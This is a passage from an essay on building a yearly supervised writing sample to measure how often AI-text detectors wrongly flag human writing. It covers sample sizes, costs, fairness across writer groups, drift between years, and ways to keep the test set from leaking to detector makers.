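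Typing checks also work badly for many writers. Dictating a first draft produces no keystrokes. People with motor impairments, children and older people may pause for reasons unrelated to composition, and people writing in a second language hesitate over words even when they are copying. Screen readers and eye-tracking keyboards also add delays. Condrey warns against applying limits based on English typing to Arabic or Japanese without new tests. Comparing a person's pauses with one another, instead of with other people's, avoids some of these problems, and Condrey cites a study of large writing assessments that found negligible differences between most demographic groups. But a collector who rejected every unusual record would lose many of the writers it is most important for a detector to judge fairly.

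Even if the checks worked equally well for everyone, selection would still be a problem, because people who agree to write under observation for money may differ from those who refuse. Crossley and colleagues accepted only adults in the United States with a keyboard and a 98% approval rate on earlier tasks. Writers who rely on a model every day may be the least willing to spend an hour without one, and a sample that lacks them could make detectors look safer than they are.

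### A small sample renewed each year

These methods could supply a modest test set of new writing whose origin can be established without judging its style. The organisers would recruit people to write answers to previously unseen questions in supervised rooms, on computers without internet access. Writers who normally dictate or use a screen reader could do so with software that doesn't rewrite sentences. Supervision would be the main evidence of authorship, so the organisers could make keystroke records voluntary and delete them after checking.

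A realistic target is to show that a detector's false-positive rate is below one in 1,000. The table shows three ways to do this with 95% confidence, and how often a detector with a true rate of one in 10,000 would pass.

| Human texts | Flags allowed | Chance that the detector passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 74% |
| 4,750 | 1 | 92% |
| 6,300 | 2 | 97% |

A reasonable compromise would be about 5,000 texts a year, each by a different person, written in 100 sessions of 50 writers. If pay, rooms and supervision cost $50 a writer, the total would be $250,000 a year. For a perfect detector to have a 95% chance of passing, no more than about one text in 14,000 could be machine-written, so keystrokes alone would not be enough.

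The organisers could divide the 5,000 into ten groups of 500, including learners of English, people who dictate, and people who use chatbots daily. If the detector flags none of the 500 in a group, that group's rate is probably below 0.6%. If the groups' sizes don't match their shares of the population, the organisers have to weight the overall rate, which makes it less precise.

Six years of samples would add up to 30,000 texts, enough to test for a rate of one in 10,000. But the result would be an average over six years, so it could hide a recent rise in the rate.

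Keeping each sample secret for a second year would let a tester run the same version of a detector on two years' writing. Any change in the results would then come from the writers or the questions, not from an update to the detector. Repeating some of the questions would help to separate those two causes. Counting the texts flagged as AI-written would reveal only large changes, since a rise from five to ten could be chance. Comparing average scores is more sensitive, at least for detectors such as Binoculars whose scores vary smoothly. With 5,000 texts in each year, the standard error of the difference between the averages is about 0.02 standard deviations. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations, which could more than double a very low false-positive rate, would be easy to detect.

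The organisers would also need to know whether supervised prose is a fair substitute for ordinary coursework. A school that kept both exam scripts and coursework from before 2022 could test this by running a detector on each. If the detector flagged them equally often, the setting probably makes little difference. If it flagged coursework more often, the false-positive rate from the supervised sample would be too low for coursework, and the size of the gap would suggest a correction.

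No developer should train on the sample while it is in use. The texts would add almost nothing to a training set of millions, and a detector trained on them could pass the test by memorising them. Commercial detectors usually run on their makers' computers, so submitting the texts in the ordinary way would give the makers copies. To avoid this, the makers would have to install their detectors on a machine that the organisers control. On the day of each session, the organisers could also timestamp a single hash covering all the essays, to prove later that nobody had replaced any after seeing the results. After two years they could publish the essays for anyone to train on.
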